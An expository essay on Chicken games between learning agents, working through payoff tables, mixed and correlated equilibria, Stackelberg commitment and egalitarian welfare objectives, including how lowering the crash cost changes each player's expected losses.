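# Chicken Games Between Learning Agents: Equilibria, Commitment and the Cost of Mutual Escalation

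## What a Chicken game is and how its losses are counted

Chicken is a game for two players in which each wants the other to give way and both suffer most if neither does. In the story behind the name, two drivers head straight towards each other, and each can either swerve or keep going. If only one swerves, that driver loses face and the other wins. If both swerve, neither wins. If neither swerves, they crash. Political scientists use the game to model nuclear crises, biologists use it to model contests between animals over food or territory, and machine learning researchers use it to test programs that learn by playing each other.

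Four payoffs describe the game when both players stand in the same position. Game theorists label them T, the temptation, for going straight against a swerving opponent; R, the reward, for both swerving; S, the "sucker's payoff", for swerving alone; and P, the punishment, for the crash. A game is Chicken if

T > R > S > P.

A driver should go straight if they expect the other to swerve, because T is above R, and swerve if they expect the other to go straight, because S is above P. Neither action is best against both of the other driver's choices, so each driver has to guess what the other will do. Both can reason that the other is sensible and will therefore swerve, which gives each of them a reason to go straight.

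### The boundary with the Prisoner's Dilemma

Chicken becomes the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most studied game in the field, if its last two payoffs are swapped so that a crash is better than swerving alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the ordering as T > R > P > S and illustrates it with two suspects in separate cells, who can each confess or keep silent. Confessing corresponds to going straight. With P above S, confessing is better whatever the other suspect does (it "strictly dominates"), so two suspects who reason correctly both confess and get P, although both would have preferred R, the payoff if both keep silent.

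Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma differ only in whether P is below or above S, as Hutter (2021) points out in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*. With his payoffs of T = 40, R = 30 and S = 0, a crash worth −30 to each player makes the game Chicken, and one worth 10 makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one stable outcome, which is bad for both players, while Chicken has two, each favouring a different player. Reducing the harm of mutual escalation to make it safer therefore has a limit, because once P exceeds S, players lose their only reason to swerve.

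### Brinkmanship and fighting animals

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare* (1959), compared the nuclear policy of his day to a sport of "youthful degenerates" who drove fast cars at each other along a white line. He objected that people thought the boys' version decadent, although the boys risked only their own lives, yet admired the statesmen on their own side for playing it with hundreds of millions of other people's lives. Russell called the policy "brinkmanship" and attributed the word to John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State. However, according to History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, Adlai Stevenson seems to have used the word first, in 1956, to criticise Dulles.

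The economist Thomas Schelling developed a theory of brinkmanship in two books of the 1960s. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) restates his argument. Carrying out a threat of war harms both sides. A threat that works harms neither, but threats can fail and accidents happen, so a prudent leader wants the smallest threat that will work. A leader cannot make a nuclear war small, but can make it uncertain by arranging in advance that defiance will create a chance of war that nobody fully controls. The expected loss from such a threat is the damage of the war multiplied by its probability, so the leader sets the expected loss by choosing the probability.

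Dixit and colleagues model the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 as Chicken in real time, with both sides holding out while the danger grows. By 22 October the Soviet leadership had decided not to let the crisis lead to war. By the 25th it was willing to withdraw its missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba, though it kept looking for a better deal. The US government knew none of this, and by Saturday the 27th it was planning an air strike for the following Monday or Tuesday. A side that intends to swerve can still come very close to a crash by delaying. The basic game leaves out timing because each player chooses once, without seeing the other's choice.

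Biologists know the same structure as the hawk-dove game. "The Logic of Animal Conflict" (1973), by John Maynard Smith and George Price, introduced a form of it. Two animals contest a resource worth V. A hawk fights for it, while a dove makes a display and gives way to a hawk. A hawk that meets a dove takes V and leaves the dove nothing. Two doves get V/2 each on average. Two hawks fight until one is injured and loses C, so they get (V − C)/2 each on average. Subtracting V/2 from every payoff and then dividing by V/2 gives two doves 0 each, a hawk and a dove 1 and −1, and two hawks −C/V each. The game therefore depends on the size of the loss from injury relative to the prize, and if V is greater than C, it is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

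### Two payoff tables

*The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rescaled payoffs for its learning programs. The first number in each cell of the table is player one's payoff, and c is the crash cost.

**Table A**

| | Player two swerves | Player two goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player one swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Player one goes straight** | 1, −1 | −c, −c |

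Levi and colleagues set c at 100 in one version and at 3 in another, which they call the "Baby Chicken Game". They say they included the milder version because it makes their plots of the solutions easier to read, so they did not design it to test the effect of the stakes. Below, full-stakes Chicken means c = 100 and reduced-stakes Chicken means c = 3. Both values are well above the boundary for Chicken at c = 1, where crashing and swerving alone are equally bad. When c is between 0 and 1, the table describes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

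Players may also randomise. Let x be the probability that player one goes straight and y the probability that player two does, each deciding independently of the other. (Levi and colleagues count the probability of swerving instead, so their x is 1 − x here.) Player one's expected payoff is the sum of the four payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its cell. The cell where both swerve contributes nothing, which leaves

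x(1 − y) − (1 − x)y − cxy = x − y − cxy.

The first term is the chance of winning, the second the chance of swerving alone, and the third the chance of a crash multiplied by its cost. The two xy terms that come from multiplying out the brackets cancel. By symmetry player two expects y − x − cxy, and the two payoffs add up to

−2cxy.

The x and y terms cancel in the sum because when one player yields to the other, the yielding player loses 1 and the other gains 1. Only crashes reduce the pair's total. If each player goes straight half the time, they crash in a quarter of their games, and the total averages −50 per game in full-stakes Chicken and −1.5 in reduced-stakes Chicken. If each goes straight one time in ten, they crash once in a hundred games, and the averages are −2 and −0.06.

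The welfare loss of a game is the gap between the highest total payoff it allows and the total the players get. In Table A the highest total is 0, so the loss is 2cxy. If one player always yields and the other never does, the welfare loss is zero, even though the first gets −1 every time and the second gets 1. Whether that is a good outcome depends on whether one cares about the total or about the player who does worse.

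Hutter's payoffs for Chicken behave differently.

**Table B**

| | Player two swerves | Player two goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player one swerves** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Player one goes straight** | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

Two players who both swerve get 60 between them here. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the total is 40, because the winner gains 10 and the loser gives up 30. A lone swerve therefore lowers the pair's total by 20, and a crash, with its total of −60, lowers it by 120. The same sum over cells as before gives player one an expected payoff of 30 + 10x − 30y − 40xy, and the welfare loss is 20x + 20y + 80xy. If each player again goes straight one time in ten, the loss is 4.8. Crashes account for 1.2 of this and lone swerves for 3.6, so counting only crashes would miss three quarters of the loss.

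Tables A and B differ in more than their units. In Table A, the reward R for both swerving is 0, which equals the average of T and S (1 and −1). In Table B, R is 30 and the average is 20. Two players who took turns going straight would therefore do as well as two who always swerved in Table A, but worse in Table B, where they would get 20 each per game instead of 30. Hutter mentions that writers on such games often require R to be above the average for this reason, a requirement Table A just fails. A result about welfare in one table may not carry over to the other, even when the players behave in the same way.

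Adding up the two players' payoffs also requires a common unit, whereas the ordering T > R > S > P does not. Suppose someone doubled all of player two's payoffs in Table A. Player two would make the same choices, since doubling does not change which of two actions gives the higher payoff. But the outcome in which player one yields would now have a total of 1, the highest in the table, and the welfare loss would be smallest if player one always gave way. Levi and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own measures of joint welfare, which change when one player's payoffs are shifted or rescaled. The problem is mild in a symmetric table with the same units for both players, but worse where the payoffs stand for the interests of two countries or two firms.

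### Best responses, equilibria and learners

A player's best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff against what the other player is doing. Player one's payoff in Table A can be written as x(1 − cy) − y, and player one controls only x. Going straight is the best response when y is below 1/c, because the bracket is then positive, and swerving is the best response when y is above 1/c. For example, in reduced-stakes Chicken, going straight against an opponent who does so half the time yields −1 on average and swerving yields −0.5, so the best response is to swerve.

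A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is pure if neither player randomises. Chicken has two pure equilibria, in which one player goes straight and the other swerves. In Table A the straight driver would drop from 1 to 0 by swerving, and the swerver would drop from −1 to −c by going straight. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain 1 by going straight. In a mixed equilibrium players randomise, each at a rate that gives the other the same expected payoff from either action. In reduced-stakes Chicken, each player goes straight a third of the time. These definitions don't specify how two players would reach an equilibrium, or which of the two pure equilibria they would reach if each hoped for a different one.

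Learning is one possible answer. A learning agent here is a program that plays a game repeatedly and adjusts its strategy based on the payoffs. The simplest example for Chicken is an agent whose entire strategy is the number x, which it raises or lowers slightly after each round.

A naive learner chooses the direction of that move as if the other player's strategy were fixed. It works out how its own payoff would change with a small change in x, and takes a step in the direction of improvement. In Table A the slope is 1 − cy, the bracket from the best response, so with a step size of δ the rule is

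new x = x + δ(1 − cy),

with x kept between 0 and 1. In reduced-stakes Chicken, against an opponent who goes straight a fifth of the time, the slope is 0.4, and a learner with a step size of 0.1 raises x by 0.04. The assumption behind the rule is false whenever the opponent is learning as well, since y then moves in the same round, by δ(1 − cx).

The size of the payoffs matters to such an agent, though not to a perfect reasoner. Multiplying every payoff in a table by ten doesn't change the best responses, but it makes each of the agent's steps ten times as long. Hutter chose payoffs that differ by much more than 1 so that the opponent's next step would noticeably affect the learner's own slope, which is partly why Table B contains 30s and 40s.

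In self-play, two copies of the same learning method play each other, each for its own payoff. For example, two naive learners might have the same step size but different starting values of x. Levi and colleagues treat self-play as a basic safety test, because a malicious opponent could otherwise ruin a method's performance by adopting the same method. The test is hard in Chicken because the game's pure equilibria require the two players to do different things. Two naive learners that follow the rule above from exactly the same starting value take the same steps and always have the same x, so they never reach an equilibrium in which one goes straight and the other swerves. To reach one, they must first differ in some way, even if only slightly in their starting values.

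## How the equilibria change when the crash is made cheaper

Lowering the crash cost c reduces the damage from each crash, but it also gives players less reason to avoid one. Which effect is larger depends on how the players behave, so the first step is to find the equilibria of Table A for any c.

### The three Nash equilibria of Table A

Players one and two go straight with probabilities x and y. Player one's best response is to go straight if y is below 1/c and to swerve if y is above 1/c. If y is exactly 1/c, both actions give player one −y, so every value of x is a best response. The same holds for player two with x and y exchanged.

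If player one does not randomise, x is either 1 or 0. Player two's only best response is then the opposite action, which gives one of the two pure equilibria.

In the remaining case, player one randomises, with x strictly between 0 and 1. This is a best response only if y = 1/c. Player two is then randomising too, which is a best response only if x = 1/c. The game therefore has one mixed equilibrium, in which each player goes straight with probability 1/c.

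Because the players randomise independently, they crash with probability 1/c². Each player's expected payoff is −1/c. This loss equals the expected damage from crashes, c × 1/c², because each player wins as often as they swerve alone, and the payoffs from those two outcomes cancel.

| | Full-stakes Chicken (c = 100) | Reduced-stakes Chicken (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Each player goes straight | 1% of the time | one third of the time |
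| Crashes | 1 game in 10,000 | 1 game in 9 |
| Each player expects | −0.01 | −0.33 |
| Each player's payoff if both always go straight | −100 | −3 |

Levi and colleagues report payoffs of −0.011 and −0.334 for players who reach the same mixture by maximising egalitarian welfare. The small differences presumably come from the study's numerical method.

### Why a cheaper crash can make players worse off

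Players do worse at the mixed equilibrium when the stakes are reduced. In a million games of full-stakes Chicken, they would crash about 100 times and lose about 10,000 each. With reduced stakes, they would crash about 111,000 times and lose about 333,000 each. The damage per crash falls by a factor of 33, but the number of crashes rises by the square of that factor.

In the mixed equilibrium, each player goes straight with the probability that makes the other indifferent between going straight and swerving. If a crash has a payoff of −100, a 1% chance that the other player goes straight is enough to offset the benefit of going straight. If the payoff is −3, the chance has to be one in three.

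At the mixed equilibrium, swerving and going straight give a player the same payoff, so the equilibrium payoff can be calculated from swerving alone. A player who swerves never crashes, and gets R if the other player also swerves and S if the other goes straight. The crash payoff therefore affects a player's equilibrium payoff only by changing how often the opponent goes straight. When the crash is less harmful, the opponent goes straight more often, and each time the opponent does so instead of swerving, a player who swerves loses R − S, which is 1 in Table A.

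A less severe crash lowers the players' expected payoffs in the mixed equilibrium only if swerving alone is worse than swerving together (S < R), as it is in Chicken proper. *Correlated Equilibria* (Roth, 2017) gives an example where R and S are equal. In its "traffic light game", a driver who stops gets 0 whatever the other does, a driver who goes alone gets 1, and a crash gives each driver −100. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/101 and expects 0. If a crash gave each driver −3 instead, each would go with probability 1/4 and still expect 0.

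The mixed equilibrium has stranger implications if the crash becomes less harmful to only one player. Suppose player two gets an armoured car, so that a crash gives player two a payoff of −3 but still gives player one −100. Player two still drives straight 1% of the time, because that keeps player one indifferent between driving straight and swerving. But player one now has to drive straight a third of the time to keep player two indifferent, so player two's expected payoff falls from −0.01 to −0.33 despite the armour. Few people would predict this, which is a reason to ask whether players would behave as the mixed equilibrium requires.

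As c falls further, the mixed equilibrium gets worse for both players. At c = 2 each player goes straight half the time, they crash in a quarter of their games, and each expects a payoff of −0.5. At c = 1.25 they go straight 80% of the time, crash in 64% of their games and expect −0.8. Close to c = 1 they crash almost every time and expect almost −1, the payoff for yielding to an opponent who goes straight.

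Below c = 1 the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In its only equilibrium, both players go straight and each gets −c, so lowering c now helps them. Players who always end up in the symmetric equilibrium therefore do worst at c = 1. If c started at 100, it would have to fall to 0.01 before these players were as well off again.

As long as c is above 1, each of the two pure equilibria gives one player 1 and the other −1, and nobody crashes. Lowering c from 100 to 3 changes neither payoff, but it weakens the swerving player's reason to keep swerving. Going straight instead would lower that player's payoff by 99 when c is 100, but by only 2 when c is 3.

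### When players miss the equilibrium

Players who are not in equilibrium can gain a great deal from lower stakes. If both are certain to go straight, each loses 100 in full-stakes Chicken and 3 in reduced-stakes Chicken. More generally, if their probabilities of going straight don't depend on the loss from a crash, c, the expected damage from crashes is proportional to c, so cutting c by 97% cuts the damage by 97%.

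Smaller mistakes give a mixed picture. Suppose each player goes straight slightly more often than the mixed equilibrium requires, with probability 1/c + e. Each then expects

−c(1/c + e)² = −1/c − 2e − ce².

The first term is smaller when the stakes are high, and the last is smaller when they are low. For c = 100 and c = 3, each player loses about 0.46 in either game when e is about 0.058. Players do better with full stakes if both exceed the equilibrium probability by less than about six percentage points, and better with reduced stakes if both exceed it by more. This margin is small in absolute terms, but in full-stakes Chicken it means going straight almost seven times as often as the equilibrium requires.

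So whether a milder crash is safer depends on how the agents respond to the stakes. It can hurt agents that adjust their behaviour accurately to the stakes, but it helps agents that tend to escalate together whatever the stakes. A method's losses in reduced-stakes Chicken are therefore a poor guide to its losses in the full-stakes game, unless one knows how its behaviour changes with c.

### The mixed equilibrium of Table B

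The economists Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, give the mixed equilibrium for any payoffs that satisfy T > R > S > P. In the letters used here, each player goes straight with probability

(T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

The numerator is the gain from going straight against a swerving opponent, and S − P is the loss from going straight against an opponent who also goes straight. In Table A the gain is 1 and the loss is c − 1, which gives 1/c again. In Table B, which comes from Hutter, they are 10 and 30, so each player goes straight a quarter of the time.

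In Table B's mixed equilibrium, a player who swerves gets 30 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 22.5. A player who goes straight gets 40 three quarters of the time and −30 otherwise, which also averages 22.5. The pair's average total is therefore 45, compared with 40 in each pure equilibrium, so the mixed equilibrium is better for the pair even though the players crash in one game out of 16. In Table A the mixed equilibrium is always worse for the pair, with an average total of −2/c compared with 0 in either pure equilibrium.

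The mixed equilibrium's higher total payoff comes from the games in which both players swerve, and it depends on a large enough crash penalty. If a crash in Table B were worth −10 instead of −30, each player in the mixed equilibrium would go straight half the time and expect 15, for a total of 30, which is less than the total in either pure equilibrium. The mixed and pure equilibria have the same total when a crash is worth −20.

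### Traffic lights and correlated equilibrium

Players crash in the mixed equilibrium because they randomise independently. *Correlated Equilibrium*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes a traffic light as a fair randomising device that has one driver go and the other wait, which prevents crashes and treats both drivers fairly.

The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the idea of correlated equilibrium in 1974. In the version in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987), chance picks a combination of actions with certain probabilities, and each player learns only their own action, as a suggestion. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from the suggestions while the others follow them. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, and so does any lottery between Nash equilibria.

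An ordinary traffic light is a lottery between the two pure equilibria of Chicken. Each driver does best by obeying it, because a driver with a green light knows that the other will wait, and a driver with a red light knows that the other will go. With the payoffs in Table A, each driver wins half the time and yields half the time, for an average of 0. This average is the same for every c above 1, so drivers who follow the light lose nothing when the crash becomes less severe within that range.

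In Table B the same light gives each driver an average of 20, which is less than the 22.5 they would get by randomising independently. It never lets both swerve, which is the outcome with the highest total. A better light would sometimes show red to both drivers. But if both always saw red, each would know that the other would swerve, and would go straight to get 40 instead of 30. A driver who sees red must therefore be unsure what the other driver sees. Utrecht University's *Expanding the solutions in game theory* illustrates this with defective traffic lights, where drivers cannot tell from their own light what the other's shows.

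Let p be the probability that player one has green and player two red, and let the reverse have probability p too. Otherwise, with probability 1 − 2p, both have red. The lights never show green to both, since that would only add crashes. A driver with green knows that the other has red, and gets 40 by going straight instead of 30 by swerving. A driver with red knows only that one of two things has happened: the other has green, which has probability p, or both have red, which has probability 1 − 2p. Given a red light, the chance that the other driver will go straight is

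p / (p + 1 − 2p) = p / (1 − p).

Swerving is a best response in Table B when this chance is at least one quarter, so p must be at least 1/5. The pair's total payoff is 60 when both have red and 40 otherwise. It averages 60 − 40p, so p should be as small as possible. The best symmetric correlated equilibrium therefore has both drivers swerve 3/5 of the time and each swerve alone 1/5 of the time. Each driver's average payoff is 26, which is 3.5 more than in the mixed equilibrium and 4 less than if both always swerved.

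At p = 1/5, a driver with a red light has the same expected payoff from obeying it by swerving as from going straight. Raising p to 1/4 makes swerving better, with an expected payoff of 20 compared with about 16.7 for going straight, and lowers each driver's average payoff only from 26 to 25.

In Table A, many correlated equilibria tie for the highest total payoff, as Forges and Ray point out for games of this kind, because the total is the same whether both drivers swerve or only one does. In these equilibria, p can be anything from 1/(c + 1) to 1/2. Both drivers can see red in up to 98% of games in full-stakes Chicken, but in no more than half of games in reduced-stakes Chicken.

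A signal also reduces how far the drivers' average payoffs fall when the crash in Table B is made less severe. If a crash is worth −10 instead of −30, p has to rise from 1/5 to 1/3, and each driver's average falls from 26 to about 23.3. Without the signal, it falls from 22.5 to 15. As the crash payoff approaches 0, where Table B stops being Chicken, the average falls towards 20 with the signal and towards 0 without it.

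### What the signal requires

Each driver has to believe that the other sees a matching light and will obey it, but the lights don't have to be fair. A light that always gave player one green would still be a correlated equilibrium, since player two would rather wait than crash. The best lights for Table B must also keep each driver's colour private, because a driver who has red and learns that the other has red too will want to go straight.

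The drivers must also agree on the probabilities. Aumann assumes that players start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have learned since, which game theorists call the common prior assumption. He shows that without it, in a two-player game like Chicken where neither action is always the better choice, both players can obey their signals while expecting almost the highest payoff in the table. In Table A, both drivers could expect to win nearly every game, even though at most one can win each game.

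Players can sometimes do without an outside signal. To replace an ordinary traffic light, two drivers could each call out "heads" or "tails" at the same moment and let driver one go if the calls match. If either driver chooses at random, the other cannot influence the result. Private lights are harder to replace because neither driver should learn the whole outcome. Forges and Ray cite proofs that, under suitable assumptions, players can reach any correlated equilibrium outcome by exchanging messages directly.

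They also describe a learning rule called regret matching, in which players shift towards actions that would have served them better in the past. Over many rounds, the frequencies of the outcomes approach the set of correlated equilibria without a mediator. But that set includes the mixed equilibrium and both pure ones, so we can't infer from this result how well the players will do.

### Do players have a reason to mix correctly?

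The standard objection to the mixed equilibrium is that it leaves each player indifferent between its actions. In reduced-stakes Chicken, a player whose opponent goes straight a third of the time gets −0.33 whether it always goes straight, always swerves or mixes the two, so its own payoff gives it no reason to choose one third. As Aumann puts the objection, a player randomises in equilibrium only to keep others from deviating. He adds that it is hard to believe serious people would settle important decisions by tossing a coin. A computer program can easily randomise, but it also has no reason of its own to choose the equilibrium probability. A naive learner's slope is zero at the equilibrium and gives it no reason to return there after the opponent moves slightly away from it.

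One reply is to read the mixture as a description of a population in which nobody randomises. A fraction 1/c of its members always go straight, the rest always swerve, and members meet at random. If the fraction of straight drivers rises above 1/c, swerving has a higher payoff than going straight, so the fraction falls again if successful types become more common. In the hawk-dove game, c is C/V, so the stable share of hawks is V/C. With a prize (V) of 10 and a loss from injury (C) of 1,000, 1% of the animals are hawks and the average payoff is 4.95. If the loss from injury is only 30, a third are hawks and the average is 3.33. Here it is plausible that less harmful fights lower the average payoff because hawks multiply.

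This reply works only if members of the population cannot tell their roles apart. If territory owners always meet intruders, and each group adjusts separately, the mixture is unstable. A slight excess of hawks among the owners makes intruders better off as doves, which in turn makes owners better off as hawks. This continues until one group always fights and the other always yields. A fixed pair of agents that adapt to each other is more like these two groups than like one population.

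The economist John Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, gave another answer, now known as purification. Real players never know each other's payoffs exactly. Suppose that each driver in Table A gets a small private bonus for going straight, which may be negative and is equally likely to lie anywhere between −A and A. A driver should go straight if 1 − cy plus the bonus is positive, and swerve if it is negative. Working out the probability that this happens when both drivers follow the same rule gives

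y = (1 + A) / (c + 2A).

With c = 3 and A = 0.1, a driver goes straight whenever the bonus is above about 0.031, which happens 34.4% of the time. This frequency approaches one third as A shrinks. Each driver almost always has a definite reason for their choice, which looks random only to the opponent, who cannot see the bonus. Purification therefore removes the need for drivers to randomise, but it does not explain how both find the right cut-off. The two pure equilibria also survive for small A, so purification gives no reason to expect the mixed one.

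Aumann drops the bonus. On his reading, each player chooses an action, and the probabilities describe the other player's beliefs about that choice. He considers mixed equilibria "quite special and rather unnatural" on this view, because players have to act as if each knew exactly what the other believed about them. A correlated equilibrium allows beliefs to vary. With the lights for Table B, a driver with green is certain that the other will swerve, while a driver with red gives the other a one in four chance of going straight.

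If the mixed equilibrium describes the players' beliefs about each other, then lowering the crash cost from 100 to 3 leads to the new mixed equilibrium only if each player's estimate of the probability that the other will go straight rises from 1% to one third. If both players still estimate it at 1%, both will go straight and crash, because going straight is now the better choice whenever that probability is below one third. If the cost instead rises from 3 to 100 and both still estimate the probability at one third, both will swerve and avoid a crash.

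## When both players commit: Stackelberg and egalitarian strategies

A driver could remove the uncertainty by committing first. Suppose player one throws the steering wheel out of the window while player two watches. Player one can now only go straight, so player two gets −1 by swerving or −c by going straight, and swerves. Game theorists call player one the leader and player two the follower, and name such games after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied firms that set their output one after the other.

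Leading has two requirements, according to Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. The leader must be unable to go back on the commitment, and the follower must see it before moving. A leader may commit to a probability as well as to an action. Let R₁(x, y) and R₂(x, y) be the two players' expected payoffs, and let b(x) be player two's best response to x:

b(x) = the y that maximises R₂(x, y).

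Player one's Stackelberg strategy is then

the x that maximises R₁(x, b(x)).

In Table A, suppose player one commits to going straight with probability x. If x is below 1/c, player two goes straight, and player one gets −1 − (c − 1)x, which is at most −1. If x is above 1/c, player two swerves and player one gets x. Player one therefore does best by committing to always go straight (x = 1), which gives a payoff of 1.

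In some games, a leader gains by randomising. In one of Conitzer's examples, the leader gets 1 without a commitment, 2 by committing to a single action, and almost 2.5 by committing to take that action slightly more than half the time. In Chicken, randomising only lowers the leader's payoff. By committing to a single action, the leader gets exactly what it would get in its favourite Nash equilibrium, so leading only lets it choose between the two pure equilibria. Conitzer explains that the best commitment never gives a leader less than a Nash or correlated equilibrium would, if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

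A mere announcement is more effective in Chicken than in Conitzer's example. The leader there would gain by breaking a promise whatever the follower did, so the follower would ignore it. A driver in Chicken who announces that they will go straight, and is believed, has no reason to change their mind unless the other driver is also going straight.

### When both players lead

In many applications, one side clearly leads. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) mentions airport security and fare inspection, where one side commits to a randomised schedule of patrols and the other can study it before acting. In Chicken, however, the two drivers have the same options, and each would rather lead.

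Basar (1972), in *On the Relative Leadership Property of Stackelberg Strategies*, discussed this problem for a type of pursuit game. In some versions of the game both players preferred the same leader, and in others each wanted to follow. When each wanted to lead, as in Chicken, he expected both to try to announce a strategy first and the faster player to succeed. But if news of the announcement arrives late, the slower player may also announce a leader's strategy, and the two strategies will not be in equilibrium.

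The outcome therefore depends on how many players lead. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player leads and the other replies, so in Table A the leader gets 1 and the follower gets −1 for any c above 1. In a Stackelberg profile, both players use the strategy they would choose as leader. Both go straight, and each gets −100 in full-stakes Chicken or −3 in reduced-stakes Chicken. This happens because each player chooses the best strategy against an opponent who watches and replies, but the opponent is also playing as leader. Levi and colleagues call this failure "The Chicken Catastrophe".

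Levi and colleagues nevertheless defend the Stackelberg profile as a sensible solution for many games. In their version of the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 10 each if both hunt a stag and 5 each if both hunt hares. Both outcomes are equilibria, but either hunter would commit to the stag as leader, so they get 10 each if both lead. Another example, the "Impossible Market", has no Nash equilibrium, and many learning methods cycle in it, with payoffs that periodically fall below −1. Two players who use their Stackelberg strategies get 0 each. If one switches to a best response, the other still gets −0.654.

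In Chicken, unlike the Stag Hunt, the players prefer different equilibria. Levi and colleagues call a game "non-coincidental" if its Stackelberg profile is not a Nash equilibrium. This definition is wider than the name suggests, because it includes the Impossible Market, which has no equilibrium for the profile to match even though both players do well by leading.

Levi and colleagues measure how much worse a player does when both lead. A player's "Stackelberg baseline" is what it gets by leading when the other replies, and its "arrogance penalty" is that baseline minus what it gets when both lead. In Table A the penalty is 1 − (−c), or 1 + c, which is 101 with full stakes and 4 with reduced stakes. In the Impossible Market the penalty is negative, because a player gets more when both lead than when it leads and the other replies.

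Making the crash milder steadily reduces the arrogance penalty, which is 2 when c reaches 1. When c is below 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a leader who commits to going straight expects the other player to go straight as well. Both get −c, as expected, so the penalty is zero and the game is coincidental.

*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) describes a stricter test for equilibria that Robert Rosenthal proposed in 1991. An equilibrium is "commitment-robust" if it remains the outcome no matter which player can commit first. Rosenthal argued that other equilibria are questionable when the rules are flexible enough to let players commit. None of Chicken's three Nash equilibria passes the test, because the game reaches a different equilibrium depending on which player commits first.

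One solution is to let the players commit jointly. *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (2019) proposes a stage before the game in which several leaders can sign a shared plan, and each may leave it to become a follower. Suppose that in the game in Table A, the plan is for both to swerve, and if one player leaves, the other may commit to going straight. Leaving would then lower a player's payoff from 0 to −1, so both would stay. Joint commitment requires an institution that can hold both players to the plan, since each would otherwise gain 1 by going straight after signing.

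### Maximising something other than one's own payoff

Levi and colleagues offer a remedy that needs no joint agreement. Each player still assumes that the other will reply selfishly, but maximises a welfare function w, which gives a score to each pair of strategies. Player one's welfare equilibrium strategy is

the x that maximises w(x, b(x)).

Despite its name, this is a strategy for one player, and two players who each use one need not be in equilibrium. Levi and colleagues consider three welfare functions:

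- **Greedy:** w = R₁, the player's own payoff. This gives the Stackelberg strategy.
- **Egalitarian:** w = min(R₁, R₂), the payoff of whichever player does worse.
- **Fairness:** w = −|R₁ − R₂|, which is highest when the payoffs are equal.

To find the egalitarian strategy in Table A, suppose first that player one chooses an x above 1/c. Player two swerves, so player one gets x and player two gets −x. The lower payoff, −x, rises as x falls towards 1/c.

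If x is below 1/c, player two goes straight and player one does worse, with a payoff of −1 − (c − 1)x. Player one's best choice in this range is x = 0, which gives a payoff of −1.

At x = 1/c, player two gets −1/c from either action. If player two swerves, player one gets 1/c, so the lower of the two payoffs is −1/c. This is better than −1 and slightly better than the lower payoff at any x above 1/c. The egalitarian player therefore goes straight with probability 1/c, if player two breaks the tie by swerving. Player two makes the same calculation, and the two strategies form the mixed equilibrium.

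Levi and colleagues' computations agree with this derivation. They report strategies for Chicken as probabilities of swerving, which for two egalitarian players are 0.989 in the full-stakes game and 0.666 in the reduced-stakes game. These give the payoffs of −0.011 and −0.334 mentioned earlier. The players go straight slightly more often than 1/c, as one would expect from a numerical search that stops where the opponent strictly prefers to swerve.

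The egalitarian strategy leads to the mixed equilibrium in every symmetric game of Chicken. An opponent that swerves does worse than the egalitarian player, so the egalitarian player goes straight as rarely as it can without tempting the opponent to go straight. In Table B, it goes straight a quarter of the time, and two egalitarian players get 22.5 each.

Maximising fairness gives the same strategy in Table A if the opponent breaks the tie in the way that equalises the payoffs. Maximising the total payoff does not single out one strategy there, because the total is 0 whether player one always goes straight and player two swerves, or player one always swerves and player two goes straight. Two players who care only about the total could therefore both decide to go straight, each expecting the other to swerve.

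An egalitarian player also expects the other to yield. Player one goes straight with probability 1/c, believing that player two will always swerve, which would give player one 1/c and player two −1/c. When both players are egalitarian, each expects 1/c but gets −1/c, a shortfall of 2/c. Moving from full to reduced stakes raises this shortfall from 0.02 to 0.67, while the shortfall for greedy players falls from 101 to 4.

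### Choosing an objective

A selfish player can do better by pursuing an objective other than its own payoff, as Levi and colleagues show with a game called Tandem. Two greedy players get −30 each, and two egalitarian players get 0 each. If only one is greedy, it gets −6.24 and its egalitarian opponent gets −11.24. A player therefore does better by being egalitarian whichever objective the other player has, so selfish designers would make both players egalitarian.

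Levi and colleagues do not give the corresponding table for Chicken, but it follows from Table A. A greedy player goes straight with probability 1 and an egalitarian player with probability 1/c. If player one is greedy and player two egalitarian, player one gets 1 − 1/c − 1 = −1/c, and player two gets 1/c − 1 − 1 = −2 + 1/c.

| Objectives | Payoffs for any c above 1 | Full stakes | Reduced stakes |
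|---|---|---|---|
| Both greedy | −c, −c | −100, −100 | −3, −3 |
| Player one greedy, player two egalitarian | −1/c, −2 + 1/c | −0.01, −1.99 | −0.33, −1.67 |
| Both egalitarian | −1/c, −1/c | −0.01, −0.01 | −0.33, −0.33 |

A player does better by being egalitarian than by being greedy when its opponent is greedy. If the opponent is egalitarian, both objectives do equally well, because the opponent goes straight exactly often enough to give the player's two actions the same expected payoff. Greed is therefore weakly dominated in this table, meaning it is sometimes worse and never better.

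This result is weaker than the one for Tandem. A player neither gains nor loses by being greedy towards an egalitarian opponent, but the opponent's payoff falls from −0.01 to −1.99 in the full-stakes game. The pair with one greedy and one egalitarian player is an equilibrium in the choice of objectives, because the greedy player cannot gain by changing and the egalitarian player would get −100 by becoming greedy.

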